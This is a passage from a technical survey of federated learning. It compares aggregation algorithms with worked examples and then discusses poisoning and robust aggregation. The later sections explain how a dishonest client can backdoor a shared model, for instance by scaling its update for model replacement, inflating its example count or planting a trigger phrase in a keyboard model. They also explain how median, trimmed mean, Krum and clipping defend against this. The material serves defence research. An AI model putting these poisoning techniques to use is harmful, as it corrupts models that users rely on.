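SCAFFOLD did no better than FedAvg on any task, and on several it did worse. Reddi had co-written the SCAFFOLD paper, so he had no reason to make it look bad. On Stack Overflow the two were nearly identical. The dataset has 342,477 clients, and 1,500 rounds of 50 clients make only 75,000 selections, so hardly any client is selected again and uses its stored $c_k$. The server's $c$ also stays close to zero, which makes the algorithm practically FedAvg. The guarantee that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for strongly convex losses is consistent with this result. It doesn't get worse as clients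 differ more, but its bound on the number of rounds includes the total number of clients divided by the number per round, which is about 6,850 here, compared with the 1,500 rounds run.

### Tests with few clients and unequal work

SCAFFOLD does better when the same clients return. Wang, Liu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 16 clients with $\alpha=0.1$ and trained a convolutional network for 100 rounds, with three random seeds. In one setting, each client made two passes over its data, or 16 to 408 local steps. In the other, each client made two to five passes, chosen at random, or up to 1,020 steps.

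| Method | Two passes | Two to five passes |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| FedProx | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| FedAvg with momentum on the clients | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| FedNova | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| SCAFFOLD | not reported | 74.7% |

Wang, Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for FedAvg and reused it for FedNova, so any bias from tuning favours FedAvg. FedNova still won by 6 to 9 points. It adds almost no overhead, so normalising client updates is an easy choice when clients do very different amounts of work. SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg by ten points but needed twice the traffic per round. FedProx did no better than FedAvg.

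However, FedAvg's settings matter nearly as much as the choice of algorithm. Adding standard momentum on the clients brought FedAvg within one point of FedNova without momentum in the first setting and within three points in the second. FedNova also gains from momentum, reaching 73.3% and 77.1%, so it still leads when both methods use it. But a paper that compares a new method with momentum to FedAvg without it would attribute much of momentum's benefit to the new method.

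### CRAFT and its baseline

The largest reported gap comes from *CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026), which starts from the observation that the average of the clients' updates can point against some of those updates. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two equally weighted clients send the updates $(3,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. The average is $(1.2,0.4)$. Its inner product with the second update is $-0.72+0.32=-0.40$, so the step probably raises the second client's loss.

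CRAFT shrinks or stretches each client's update to length 1 and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $U$. It then looks for a global update $g$ whose inner product with each row equals that client's weight, which is always positive. In the example both weights are 0.5, and the only solution is $(0.5,1.0)$, which agrees with both clients. A real network has far more parameters than clients, so there are many solutions, and CRAFT picks the one closest to the previous round's direction $\hat g$:

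$$g=\hat g+U^{\dagger}(\rho-U\hat g).$$

$\rho$ lists the clients' weights, and $U^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest correction that satisfies the conditions. CRAFT computes this correction separately for each layer. It sends no extra data, but the server needs access to each client's individual update and has to store it, and the computation grows with the square of the number of clients per round.

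The experiments are also a useful comparison of the older methods, because Wang, Liu and Thuerey proposed none of them. The experiments used $\alpha=0.1$ for the photographs and one local pass per round. The figures are mean test accuracy across clients, in percent.

| Task and network | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova | Server momentum | FedAdam | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, fully connected | 57.0 | 56.5 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 63.8 | 70.6 |
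| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 63.6 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 62.1 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100, small convolutional | 33.5 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 35.6 | 35.6 | 38.1 | 46.3 | 41.2 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, residual | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 39.8 |

FedProx again performs about the same as FedAvg, and FedNova always does slightly better. Server momentum helps on every task, but FedAdam does worse than FedAvg on both tasks that use the small convolutional network. CRAFT performs best throughout, with a lead that ranges from 2.4 to 45 points.

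The 45-point gap probably reflects undertraining of FedAvg more than differences between clients. When Wang, Liu and Thuerey made the clients more alike by raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, FedAvg improved only from 35.6% to 39.0%. Server momentum fell from 46.3% to 36.6%, which suggests a problem with tuning or with the length of training. The residual networks were also trained with 1,000 clients, so each client had about 50 images. With a fifth of those set aside for testing and a batch size of 20, a client took two or three steps per round, or roughly 1,000 to 1,500 over the 500 rounds. McMahan and colleagues gave each client 50 steps per round for 630 rounds when they reached 82% on CIFAR-10, though their clients were IID.

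The search over learning rates would not have fixed this. It covered four client rates up to 0.1 and three server rates up to 1, so the server could shrink FedAvg's small updates but not enlarge them. CRAFT first rescales every update to length 1, so its step size doesn't depend on how far the clients moved. Some of its lead may come from taking larger steps, and a test with higher server rates or more local passes would show how much. Treating layers separately also matters a lot. Without it, and with 100 clients per round, CRAFT scored 46.2% on CIFAR-10 with the residual network, the same as server momentum.

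The results with the small convolutional network are a better guide. Those tests used 100 clients with ten times as much data each, and CRAFT's advantage held over three random seeds. CRAFT also does more than FedAvg for the clients that a shared model serves worst. On handwriting, the worst-off tenth of clients averaged 47.4% accuracy with CRAFT and 30.5% with FedAvg.

### Does theory overstate the harm?

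Many of these methods exist because theory predicts that FedAvg suffers when clients' data differ. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that the usual assumption, bounded gradient dissimilarity, measures the wrong thing, because it ignores the possibility that the clients' drifts cancel when the server averages them. They propose to measure what is left after averaging. Start every client at the shared optimum $w^\star$, let it take $u$ steps to reach $w_k$, and compute the average drift at the optimum:

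$$\rho=\Big\lVert\frac{1}{\eta u}\sum_k p_k\,(w^\star-w_k)\Big\rVert .$$

In the two-client problem, the average model moves from 8 to 6.39 and $\rho=1.61$, so the drifts cancel only partly. Wang, Das and colleagues construct a regression problem with many clients. All clients label data by the same rule, but their inputs differ and their labels contain random errors. The errors are independent, so they push clients in unrelated directions. With $n$ examples on each of $M$ clients, $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nM}$, while the difference between gradients shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 clients, the extra factor of $1/\sqrt M$ is $1/100$. As the number of clients grows without limit, FedAvg converges to the right answer in this problem, and more local steps speed this up.

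They also measured the drift on real data, with handwriting split by writer and Stack Overflow posts split by user. They first trained a model with ordinary SGD to approximate $w^\star$. As they increased the number of local steps, the average drift stayed near zero, while the bound used in earlier proofs kept growing. At two intermediate points of a FedAvg run on handwriting, that bound was about ten times too large.

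This is good evidence that drift is small in large, naturally divided populations. It doesn't carry over to clients that each hold a single class, or to ten hospitals, which are too few for their drifts to cancel out. Wang, Das and colleagues accept that FedAvg performs worse on artificially divided data. Their convergence theorem also assumes strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

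Reddi and colleagues found that SCAFFOLD and FedAvg perform about equally on many realistic datasets. This has been cited as evidence that clients drift little in practice, but it is a weak argument. On Stack Overflow, clients so rarely took part again that SCAFFOLD could hardly have corrected any drift that did exist. The results for FedAdam are more informative. FedAdam beat FedAvg by a wide margin on next-word prediction, where drift is close to zero, so differences between clients are probably not what held FedAvg back. The plain server step is a more likely cause.

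When the drift at the optimum is large, Wang, Das and colleagues recommend training personalised models instead of searching for a better optimiser. *Beyond Aggregation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedDRM, which trains a network to predict both the label of a piece of data and the client it came from. The server could then, for example, direct a new patient to the hospital whose records look most similar. The paper reports better accuracy than standard federated methods, but FedDRM partly solves a different problem, since one shared model no longer has to serve everyone.

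### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these comparisons start from random parameters, but a company can often train a model on public data first and use federated learning to adapt it. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, tested how much this pretraining changes the ranking. They combined five kinds of local training with three server optimisers to get 15 methods, including FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova and FedAdam. They ran each method on CIFAR-10, handwriting, Stack Overflow and Reddit comments, with three seeds each, and searched automatically over client and server learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to 10. Two members of the team had worked on methods that lost. Jianyu Wang had led the work on FedNova, and Maziar Sanjabi had co-written the FedProx paper.

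Every plotted method was more accurate after the same number of rounds when it started from a pretrained model, and the gaps between methods were much smaller. The order of the methods also changed. FedAdam with ordinary SGD on the clients did consistently well, particularly on the two text tasks, and the choice of server optimiser mattered more than any of the techniques for handling differences between clients. FedNova beat plain SGD from a random start when 30% of clients made a variable number of passes over their data, but FedAdam with plain SGD clients beat FedNova from a pretrained start. FedProx may have had a slight handicap, since the paper describes the FedProx penalty as tuned in one place and as fixed at 0.1 in another.

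Pretraining also narrowed the gap between IID and non-IID clients. Nguyen and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a different collection of photographs, so the networks still had to adapt to the new task. Zhao and colleagues had earlier seen a pretrained network lose accuracy under FedAvg, but they had pretrained it on the same task, so it had little left to learn and could easily get worse.

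A better starting loss doesn't fully explain the improvement. One network began CIFAR-10 with a higher loss when pretrained (2.71) than when random (1.90), and still learned faster from the pretrained start. Pretraining consistently lowered the sharpest curvature of the loss at the start, from 4,843 to 662 on CIFAR-10 and from 356 to 26 on handwriting, but only from 185 to 151 on Stack Overflow. It also made the clients' updates point in more similar directions, whereas from a random start they were almost at right angles to each other. Both changes should reduce the harm from drift, and Nguyen and colleagues could increase the number of local passes on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

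Their text experiments included DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2. It is much smaller than current language models, so the result is only suggestive for federated fine-tuning today. But fine-tuning always starts from a pretrained model, and they found the specialised methods least useful in that case.

Pretraining also weakens the case for local steps. On CIFAR-10 and Stack Overflow, pretrained models trained with FedAdam did almost as well when each client sent back a single gradient over all its data (as in FedSGD) as when each client trained locally for a full pass. Local steps still reduced communication somewhat, but much less than they did when training started from random weights.

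## What can one dishonest client do to an average?

All the methods so far assume that every client trains as instructed. The server can't check this because it sees only what a client sends back, not the data or the training. A client can therefore corrupt the global model by training on false data or sending false updates, which researchers call poisoning.

An untargeted attack makes the model worse at its task overall. A backdoor attack leaves the model accurate on almost all inputs but makes it give the attacker's chosen answer on a few. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and a keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Untargeted attacks are easier to notice because overall accuracy falls. An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor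 unless it includes the attacker's inputs.

Attackers also differ in how much they control. In data poisoning, a client trains correctly on corrupted examples, such as images with the wrong labels. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any update. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of both kinds, reports that model poisoning is mostly untargeted, while data poisoning usually targets particular inputs.

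A client that may send anything is called Byzantine, a term from research on unreliable computer networks. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume that Byzantine clients know the server's aggregation rule, see all the other updates and can work together. Few real attackers know that much, but *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) defends the assumption, arguing that a method that withstands such an attacker also withstands weaker ones. The assumption also covers accidental failures, such as software bugs.

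### Why no weighted average is safe

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can control any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Suppose $m$ clients report and the server computes $\sum_k \lambda_k \Delta_k$. If client $m$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$\Delta_m = \frac{1}{\lambda_m}\Big(U - \sum_{k<m}\lambda_k\Delta_k\Big).$$

The server multiplies this by $\lambda_m$ and adds the other terms, which cancel, leaving $U$. That is the whole proof.

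Suppose ten equally weighted clients each send an update for one parameter, and nine of them send 1.0. The tenth can make the mean equal any $U$ by sending $10U-9$. If it sends −9, the mean is 0 and the parameter doesn't move. If it sends −19, the mean is −1.0 and the parameter moves by 1.0 in the opposite direction from the other nine updates.

The median of the ten values is 1.0 in both cases. The trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other eight, is also 1.0. The median and trimmed mean stay at 1.0 even if the tenth client sends minus one million, while the mean falls to about −100,000.

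The lemma covers all the ways of averaging compared earlier, from the corrected FedAvg to the plain average, because each is a weighted sum once the server knows who has reported. FedProx and SCAFFOLD also average what clients return, so they are equally exposed. The server could give the dishonest client a weight of zero only if it knew which client that was. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) point out that averaging a random subset of the updates doesn't solve the problem either, because they assume the attacker also knows the server's random choices.

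### False example counts

In FedAvg, a client can also gain influence by overstating its example count, which the server has to trust, even if its update is not unusual. Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each and one of them claims 10,000. The total becomes 10,900, and that client's weight rises from 10% to about 92%. If it returns −1.0 and the other nine return 1.0, the average is −0.83 instead of 0.80.

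Smaller lies about data quantity also do harm, even if the client trains honestly. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), ten of 100 clients trained in each round, and one client claimed three times its true amount of data. On a non-IID split of CIFAR-10, this lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 2.58%. FedProx, SCAFFOLD and Ditto lost between 3.2% and 3.79%.

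Wu and colleagues propose estimating the true count from the client's training. A client that takes more steps usually moves its model further, so the distance moved, divided by the learning rate and the average gradient, indicates the number of steps. A small extra network on the client computes a correction factor, which the server checks against a learned range of expected values. With this method, accuracy stayed almost the same as with honest clients. However, the client also supplies the average gradient and the correction factor, so the method probably works better against clients that only misreport their counts than against an attacker who controls the software.

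A plain average removes the problem by ignoring the counts, but it then optimises a different objective. FedNova adds a similar weakness because it divides each update by the number of local steps the client reports. If ten equal clients each take 60 steps in a round and one of them reports taking only a single step, that client gets more than 50 times its proper influence.

### Replacing the model in one round

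The exact attack in Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires knowing what everyone else sent. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a client can take over the model without knowing this. The attacker first trains a model $w^b$ that does the normal task well but contains a backdoor. If its weight in the average is $p$, an ordinary upload would pass only a fraction $p$ of its change on to the global model. The attacker therefore multiplies the change by $1/p$ before sending it. With a server learning rate of 1, the server computes

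$$w_{t+1} = w_t + p\cdot\frac{w^b-w_t}{p} + \sum_{\text{others}} p_k\Delta_k = w^b + \sum_{\text{others}} p_k\Delta_k .$$

If an attacker scales up its update to offset the averaging, the new global model is the attacker's chosen model plus the honest clients' share of the average. That share is small once training has nearly converged, so the result is close to what the attacker wants. Suppose there are ten equal clients, a parameter is at 1.00, and the attacker wants it at 1.50. The attacker sends +5.0, ten times the change it wants. If the other nine clients each send +0.01, the new value is 1.509.

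In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a single attacker chosen for one round gave the global model 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, model replacement reached 50% backdoor accuracy with eight compromised participants, whereas data poisoning needed 400.

Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, were less alarmed. In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack's success depended heavily on the share of dishonest clients and declined when that share was below 1%. Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, they let honest clients hold correctly labeled examples of the targeted inputs, so later rounds could repair the damage. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used a different standard, counting an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, although theirs usually lasted for many. Attackers can insert a backdoor in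 one round but may need more dishonest clients to keep it there.

### What a robust rule can promise

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean with a function that a few clients can't move very far. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition that makes such rules comparable. Suppose $m$ clients report and at most $q$ of them are Byzantine. A rule $A$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every group $S$ of $m-q$ clients with average update $\bar\Delta_S$,

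$$\lVert A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m)-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\lVert\Delta_k-\bar\Delta_S\rVert^2 .$$

The sum on the right, divided by $|S|$, is the variance of the group's updates. The condition must hold for every possible group because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. No finite $\kappa$ works for the mean, because one client can move the mean arbitrarily far.

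No rule can have a coefficient below $q/(m-2q)$. With 100 clients, this limit is 0.125 if ten are dishonest and 2 if forty are, and it grows without bound as the number of dishonest clients approaches fifty. If fifty clients return 1.0 and the other fifty return −9, either group could be the honest one.

Allouah and colleagues also show how the coefficient $\kappa$ affects training when each client sends one full gradient per round, as in FedSGD. If the honest clients' gradients vary by at most $\zeta^2$ around their average, the squared gradient of the honest clients' loss ends up no larger than about $4\kappa\zeta^2$. If the honest clients are identical, $\zeta=0$ and this limit is zero for any finite $\kappa$. Otherwise some error can remain, however long training runs.

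### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values separately for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, removes a fixed share from both ends and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved error rates for both, with IID clients that each send a full gradient. If every client holds $s$ examples, the distance from the optimum for a strongly convex loss is of order

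$$\underbrace{\frac{q}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt s}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{ms}}}_{\text{trimmed mean}}\;+\underbrace{\frac1s}_{\text{median only}} .$$

No rule can improve on the first two terms. With 1,000 clients, 100 examples each and 5% of clients dishonest, the three terms are about 0.005, 0.003 and 0.010, ignoring constants. The third term, which only the median has, is the largest, so the trimmed mean is the better choice when many clients each hold little data, as phones do.

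Both rules tolerate any share of attackers below one half. The median requires only that gradients have limited variance and aren't too skewed, and the server doesn't need to estimate the number of attackers. The trimmed mean must remove a share of values from each end that is at least as large as the attackers' share, so the server needs an upper limit on their number. It also requires that extreme gradients be very rare.

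Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median also requires at least four times as many clients as parameters, which is hard to meet. The digit network in the FedAvg paper would need more than 6.6 million clients in a round. Allouah and colleagues later proved coefficients for the median and the trimmed mean that don't depend on the number of parameters. When few clients are dishonest, the trimmed mean's coefficient is close to the lowest possible value, but the median's stays around 1.

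These rules count every client equally. To keep FedAvg's weights, *Federated Learning*, a 2021 overview for signal-processing researchers, suggests multiplying each update by $m$ times the client's weight before applying the rule. A client can then still do damage by overstating its number of examples. In the example where one client claims 10,000 examples, each honest update of 1.0 shrinks to 0.09, and so does the median. The attacker can't choose the result, but it slows training elevenfold.

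### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Blanchard and colleagues, who named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, define it in two steps:

1. For each client, add up the squared distances from its update to the $m-q-2$ closest other updates. This sum is the client's score.
2. Use the update with the lowest score as the new global update and discard the others.

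Counting only the closest updates helps protect against two dishonest clients working together. If the server chose the update closest to all the others, one client could send an extreme update to shift the centre, and the second could send an update at that new centre and be chosen.

Krum's guarantee requires $2q+2<m$, where $q$ of the $m$ clients are dishonest, so it allows at most 48 dishonest clients out of 100. The server has to know $q$, and the honest clients must draw IID data and have gradients that aren't too noisy. With ten clients and one attacker, the typical error in a client's gradient must be less than about a fifth of the true gradient's length. This condition fails near the optimum, where the true gradient shrinks towards zero, unless clients use larger batches. The server also has to compare every pair of updates, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 clients.

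Krum discards most of the honest clients' work, so practitioners usually prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the $j$ updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues proposed it as an extension, but nobody had proved that it was robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, did so. They count one more neighbour in each score and show that Multi-Krum tolerates any dishonest minority. For $j\le m-q$, its coefficient is at most

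$$\frac{m-q}{m-2q}\,\min\left\{(1+\sqrt2)^2,\ \left(\sqrt{\frac{m-2q}{j}}+\sqrt{\frac{2q}{j}}+\frac{q}{j}\right)^{2}\right\}.$$

The constant on the left is the bound for Krum, where $j=1$. The bound starts to improve only when $j$ is large enough, at around 17% of the clients if few are dishonest. With 100 clients, ten of them dishonest, the coefficients lie in these ranges:

| Rule | At least | At most |
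|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 updates | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Any rule | 0.125 | |

For any numbers of clients and attackers, the upper bound for Multi-Krum is above the lower bound for Krum, so the analysis doesn't prove that Multi-Krum is more robust. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also loose when there are few attackers. With none, Multi-Krum can average all the updates and makes no error, but the formula gives 1. The argument for preferring Multi-Krum therefore still rests mainly on experiments, several of which Bareilles and colleagues cite.

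### Norm clipping

Norm clipping keeps the average but limits the length of each update. The server chooses a threshold $M$ and replaces $\Delta_k$ with

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M)} .$$

Updates shorter than $M$ stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length $M$. With $M=2$, the client that sent −9 counts as −2, and the average of the ten clients is 0.7 instead of 0.

Clipping has no fixed share of attackers at which it breaks down. Each attacker can add at most $M$ times its weight to a round's average, so the damage grows with the number of attackers and can build up over many rounds. Clipping doesn't assume that clients hold similar data, but it doesn't protect against false example counts, because a client with 92% of the weight would still control the result.

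How well clipping works depends on the threshold. Sun and colleagues trained with 30 clients per round, one of them an attacker. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task, but a threshold of 5 did not stop it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that clipping gradients at a fixed threshold before applying a robust aggregation rule helps against some attacks but not others.

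Clients can clip their own updates before uploading them, so clipping is compatible with secure aggregation. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum conflict with it because they require the server to see individual updates.

### When the honest clients differ

All these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious. The next table shows their results on two sets of ten values. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end, Krum and Multi-Krum allow for one attacker, and Multi-Krum averages nine updates.

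| Rule | Nine clients at 1.0, one at −9 | Six clients at −1, four at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Median | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| Krum | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Norm clipping at 2 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

If the client at −9 is dishonest, the right answer is 1.00. But it might be the only hospital that treats a rare disease, and then the right answer is 0, which only the mean gives. We can't tell from the values which is true. In the other column, every client is honest, but the median and Krum ignore four clients out of ten.

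Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the accuracy lost by using robust rules when there are no attackers. They used 20 clients and a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. With IID clients, the mean, Krum and the median all reached about 98% accuracy. With non-IID clients, the mean still reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

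Preparing for more attackers increases the error when every client is honest. In the second column of the table, dropping one, two, three or four values from each end gives trimmed means of −0.25, −0.33, −0.50 and −1.00, compared with the true −0.20. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) prove in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that, in general, the more Byzantine clients a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. If a server doesn't know $q$, a cautiously high guess therefore adds error in every round, but a guess that is too low removes the guarantee.

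Differences between clients also reduce the number of attackers that any rule can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use the bounded-dissimilarity condition from the convergence proofs, in which honest gradients vary by at most $\zeta^2+\psi^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee anything unless

$$\frac{q}{m}<\frac{1}{2+\psi^2},$$

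and that below this limit the worst-case error is still at least of order $\frac{q}{m-(2+\psi^2)q}\,\zeta^2$. The familiar limit of one half applies only when $\psi=0$. With $\psi^2=8$, ten dishonest clients out of 100 are already too many. For a population split evenly between the two kinds of client in the earlier two-client problem, $\psi^2$ has to be slightly above 0.36, which lowers the limit to about 42%.

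The proof uses three groups of clients. Two groups of $q$ clients have sharply curved losses with minima far apart, and the remaining clients have losses so flat that they barely change from one model to another. Either sharp group could be the dishonest one, and the server can't tell which, so any model it chooses is far from the optimum in one of the two cases. A larger $\psi$ allows the remaining clients' losses to be flatter and the two minima to be further apart.

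Some of the loss is avoidable, because the median and Krum do worse than the theory requires. Karimireddy and colleagues put the updates into random groups of $s$, average each group, and apply the robust rule to the averages. The averages are more alike than the original updates, but one dishonest client corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of corrupted inputs can rise by a factor of $s$. *Fixing by Mixing* avoids this increase by replacing each update with the average of its $m-q$ nearest neighbours, counting itself, before applying the rule. For the six clients at −1 and four at +1, this changes the median from −1.00 to −0.33.

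With this mixing step, the coefficients of the median and Krum become proportional to $q/m$ when few clients are dishonest, which is the best possible order. Mixing can't help a server decide whether an outlier is honest. With nine clients at 1.0 and one at −9, the median after mixing is still 1.00, whether or not the client at −9 is honest.

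## How do robustness studies use FedAvg, and what have they shown?

The proofs about the mean and its robust replacements describe the worst that an attacker could do. Researchers measure how much damage attacks do to actual networks by training the same model many times, with and without dishonest clients, and changing the server's aggregation rule between runs. Most of these studies include FedAvg, but they use the name for several different things.

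### One name, three uses

Robustness studies use the name FedAvg for three things. It can mean the undefended baseline, in which the server averages whatever clients send and the damage shows how strong the attack is. It can mean the attack-free run, in which every client is honest and the model reaches the accuracy that a defence should preserve. It can also mean the training procedure around a defence, in which clients take several local steps and the server may combine their updates by taking, say, a median instead of an average.

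*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the undefended mean and the attack-free run in the same row of a table. The experiment used MNIST and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and all 100 took part in every round. The figures below are the percentages of test images the model misclassified. In the noise attack, malicious clients send random numbers. In the Trim attack, they craft updates that shift the trimmed mean and the median as far as possible. In the Min-Max attack, they keep their updates no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. FoundationFL is the paper's proposed defence.

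| Server's rule | No attack | Noise | Trim attack | Min-Max attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, labelled "FedAvg" | 5 | 90 | 32 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 6 | 27 | 19 |
| Median | 5 | 16 | 23 | 19 |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 5% in the top left is the target for every defence. The rest of the top row shows the error each attack causes with the undefended mean, and 90% is the error rate of random guessing among ten digits. The "no attack" column shows how much error each defence adds by itself, which is one point for the trimmed mean. Under the Min-Max attack, the trimmed mean cuts the error from 90% to 19%, which is still 14 points above the target. Almost any defence looks good next to 90%, so comparisons with the attack-free run and with older defences are more informative.

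The undefended mean doesn't always have the highest error. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the Trim attack raised the mean's error to 38% and the trimmed mean's to 47%. When Fang and colleagues gave each MNIST client only four of the ten digits, the same attack left the mean at 13% error, the trimmed mean at 42% and the median at 58%. The attack targets the trimmed mean and the median, which also discard honest clients with unusual data.

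Backdoors also do not show up in error rates. On a dataset of smartphone movements, one backdoor left the error rate under mean aggregation unchanged at 5% but worked on 91% of the inputs that carried the attacker's trigger.

Fang and colleagues use "FedAvg" only for the server's rule, an unweighted mean of the updates. In their variant "FoundationFL + FedAvg", for example, the server adds its extra updates and then averages everything. The name doesn't indicate how much clients train locally, and training here is slow, taking 2,000 rounds at a learning rate of 1/3,200 to reach 95% accuracy. McMahan and colleagues needed only 173 rounds to reach 99%, even with two digits per client. The networks and data splits differ, but the 5% error clearly isn't the best that FedAvg can do on this task.

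### Is FedAvg the default?

Only a narrow majority of defence studies use FedAvg as the training procedure. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experimental setups of 50 papers that propose or test defences. Twenty trained with FedSGD, one used both algorithms, and nearly all the rest used FedAvg.

Most of the field's foundational papers use FedSGD, namely those that introduced Krum, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, and bucketing. Researchers who prove theorems about Byzantine clients inherited FedSGD from work on unreliable data centres, where each machine sends a gradient at every step, and they usually run their experiments in the same setting as their proofs. Papers on backdoors mostly use FedAvg.

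Zhang and colleagues found a stronger pattern in their survey of poisoning, which comes with a benchmark called FLPoison. They classify seven of their eight model-poisoning attacks as built on FedSGD, and all five attacks that combine false data with manipulated training as built on FedOpt. Of their 17 defences, they classify 11 as built on FedSGD, five on FedOpt and only one on FedAvg. That one replaces the weighted mean with a weighted geometric median. They also found from algorithm descriptions and code that some data-poisoning papers naming FedAvg actually implement FedOpt with a server learning rate of 1.

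The two surveys therefore label the same papers differently. Khan and colleagues list norm clipping, CRFL (which clips and adds noise to the global model) and FLTrust (which compares clients with a model the server trains itself) under FedAvg, while Zhang and colleagues list all three under FedOpt. When the server takes the mean at a server learning rate of 1, the two labels mean the same thing.

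Whether clients send whole models or updates can matter for a defence, though. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum give the same new model either way, because subtracting the old global model from every input just shifts the result. Norm clipping can give different results. If a model has length 100 and honest updates have length 1, a threshold of 2 leaves the updates unchanged but would shrink a whole model to a fiftieth of its length. FLTrust measures angles between updates, and two models that start from the same $w_t$ point in nearly the same direction even if their updates are opposed. Defences like these need updates, whatever the paper calls its algorithm.

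The meaning of "FedSGD" has also changed. In McMahan and colleagues' version, each client computed its gradient on all its data, but in both surveys a client uses one random batch, such as 64 images. That gradient is much noisier, which makes an attacker harder to detect.

### Why local steps change the result

Khan and colleagues argue that FedSGD exaggerates the damage attacks do. Their main example uses MNIST, trimmed-mean aggregation and an attack called Stat-Opt, which estimates the direction in which honest clients are moving the model and pushes it the opposite way. Accuracy fell from 96% to 81% with FedSGD, but only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg.

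The FedSGD figures come from an earlier paper that trained for 2,000 rounds, while the FedAvg figures come from Khan and colleagues' 50-round experiments. Their own FedSGD run on MNIST gave a similar result, with accuracy falling from 92% to 80%. However, they tuned the FedAvg settings for accuracy and copied the FedSGD settings from earlier defence papers, so the comparison mixes the effect of local steps with the effect of tuning. They also found that FedAvg did better than FedSGD on all four image datasets they tried, with and without the attack, using 5% to 20% as many rounds. Even with FedAvg, the attack caused losses of up to 50% on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean.

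Their explanation is that faster training gives attackers less time. That can't be the whole reason, since honest clients also get fewer rounds. The outcome depends on how far attackers can push the model in a round compared with how far honest clients move it.

A simple calculation shows why local steps could improve that balance. Suppose every honest client's gradient is a shared direction of size $g$ plus random batch noise of size $\sigma$. After $u$ small steps, the client has moved about $\eta u g$ in the shared direction, while the noise has partly cancelled and adds only about $\eta\sqrt{u}\,\sigma$. A robust rule stops attackers from going far outside the spread of honest updates, so the most they can push, relative to honest progress, is roughly

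$$\frac{\eta\sqrt{u}\,\sigma}{\eta u g}=\frac{1}{\sqrt u}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{g}.$$

With 100 local steps, attackers have a tenth as much room to hide malicious updates as with one. The calculation leaves out client drift, which grows in proportion to the number of steps $u$, so extra steps don't cancel it.

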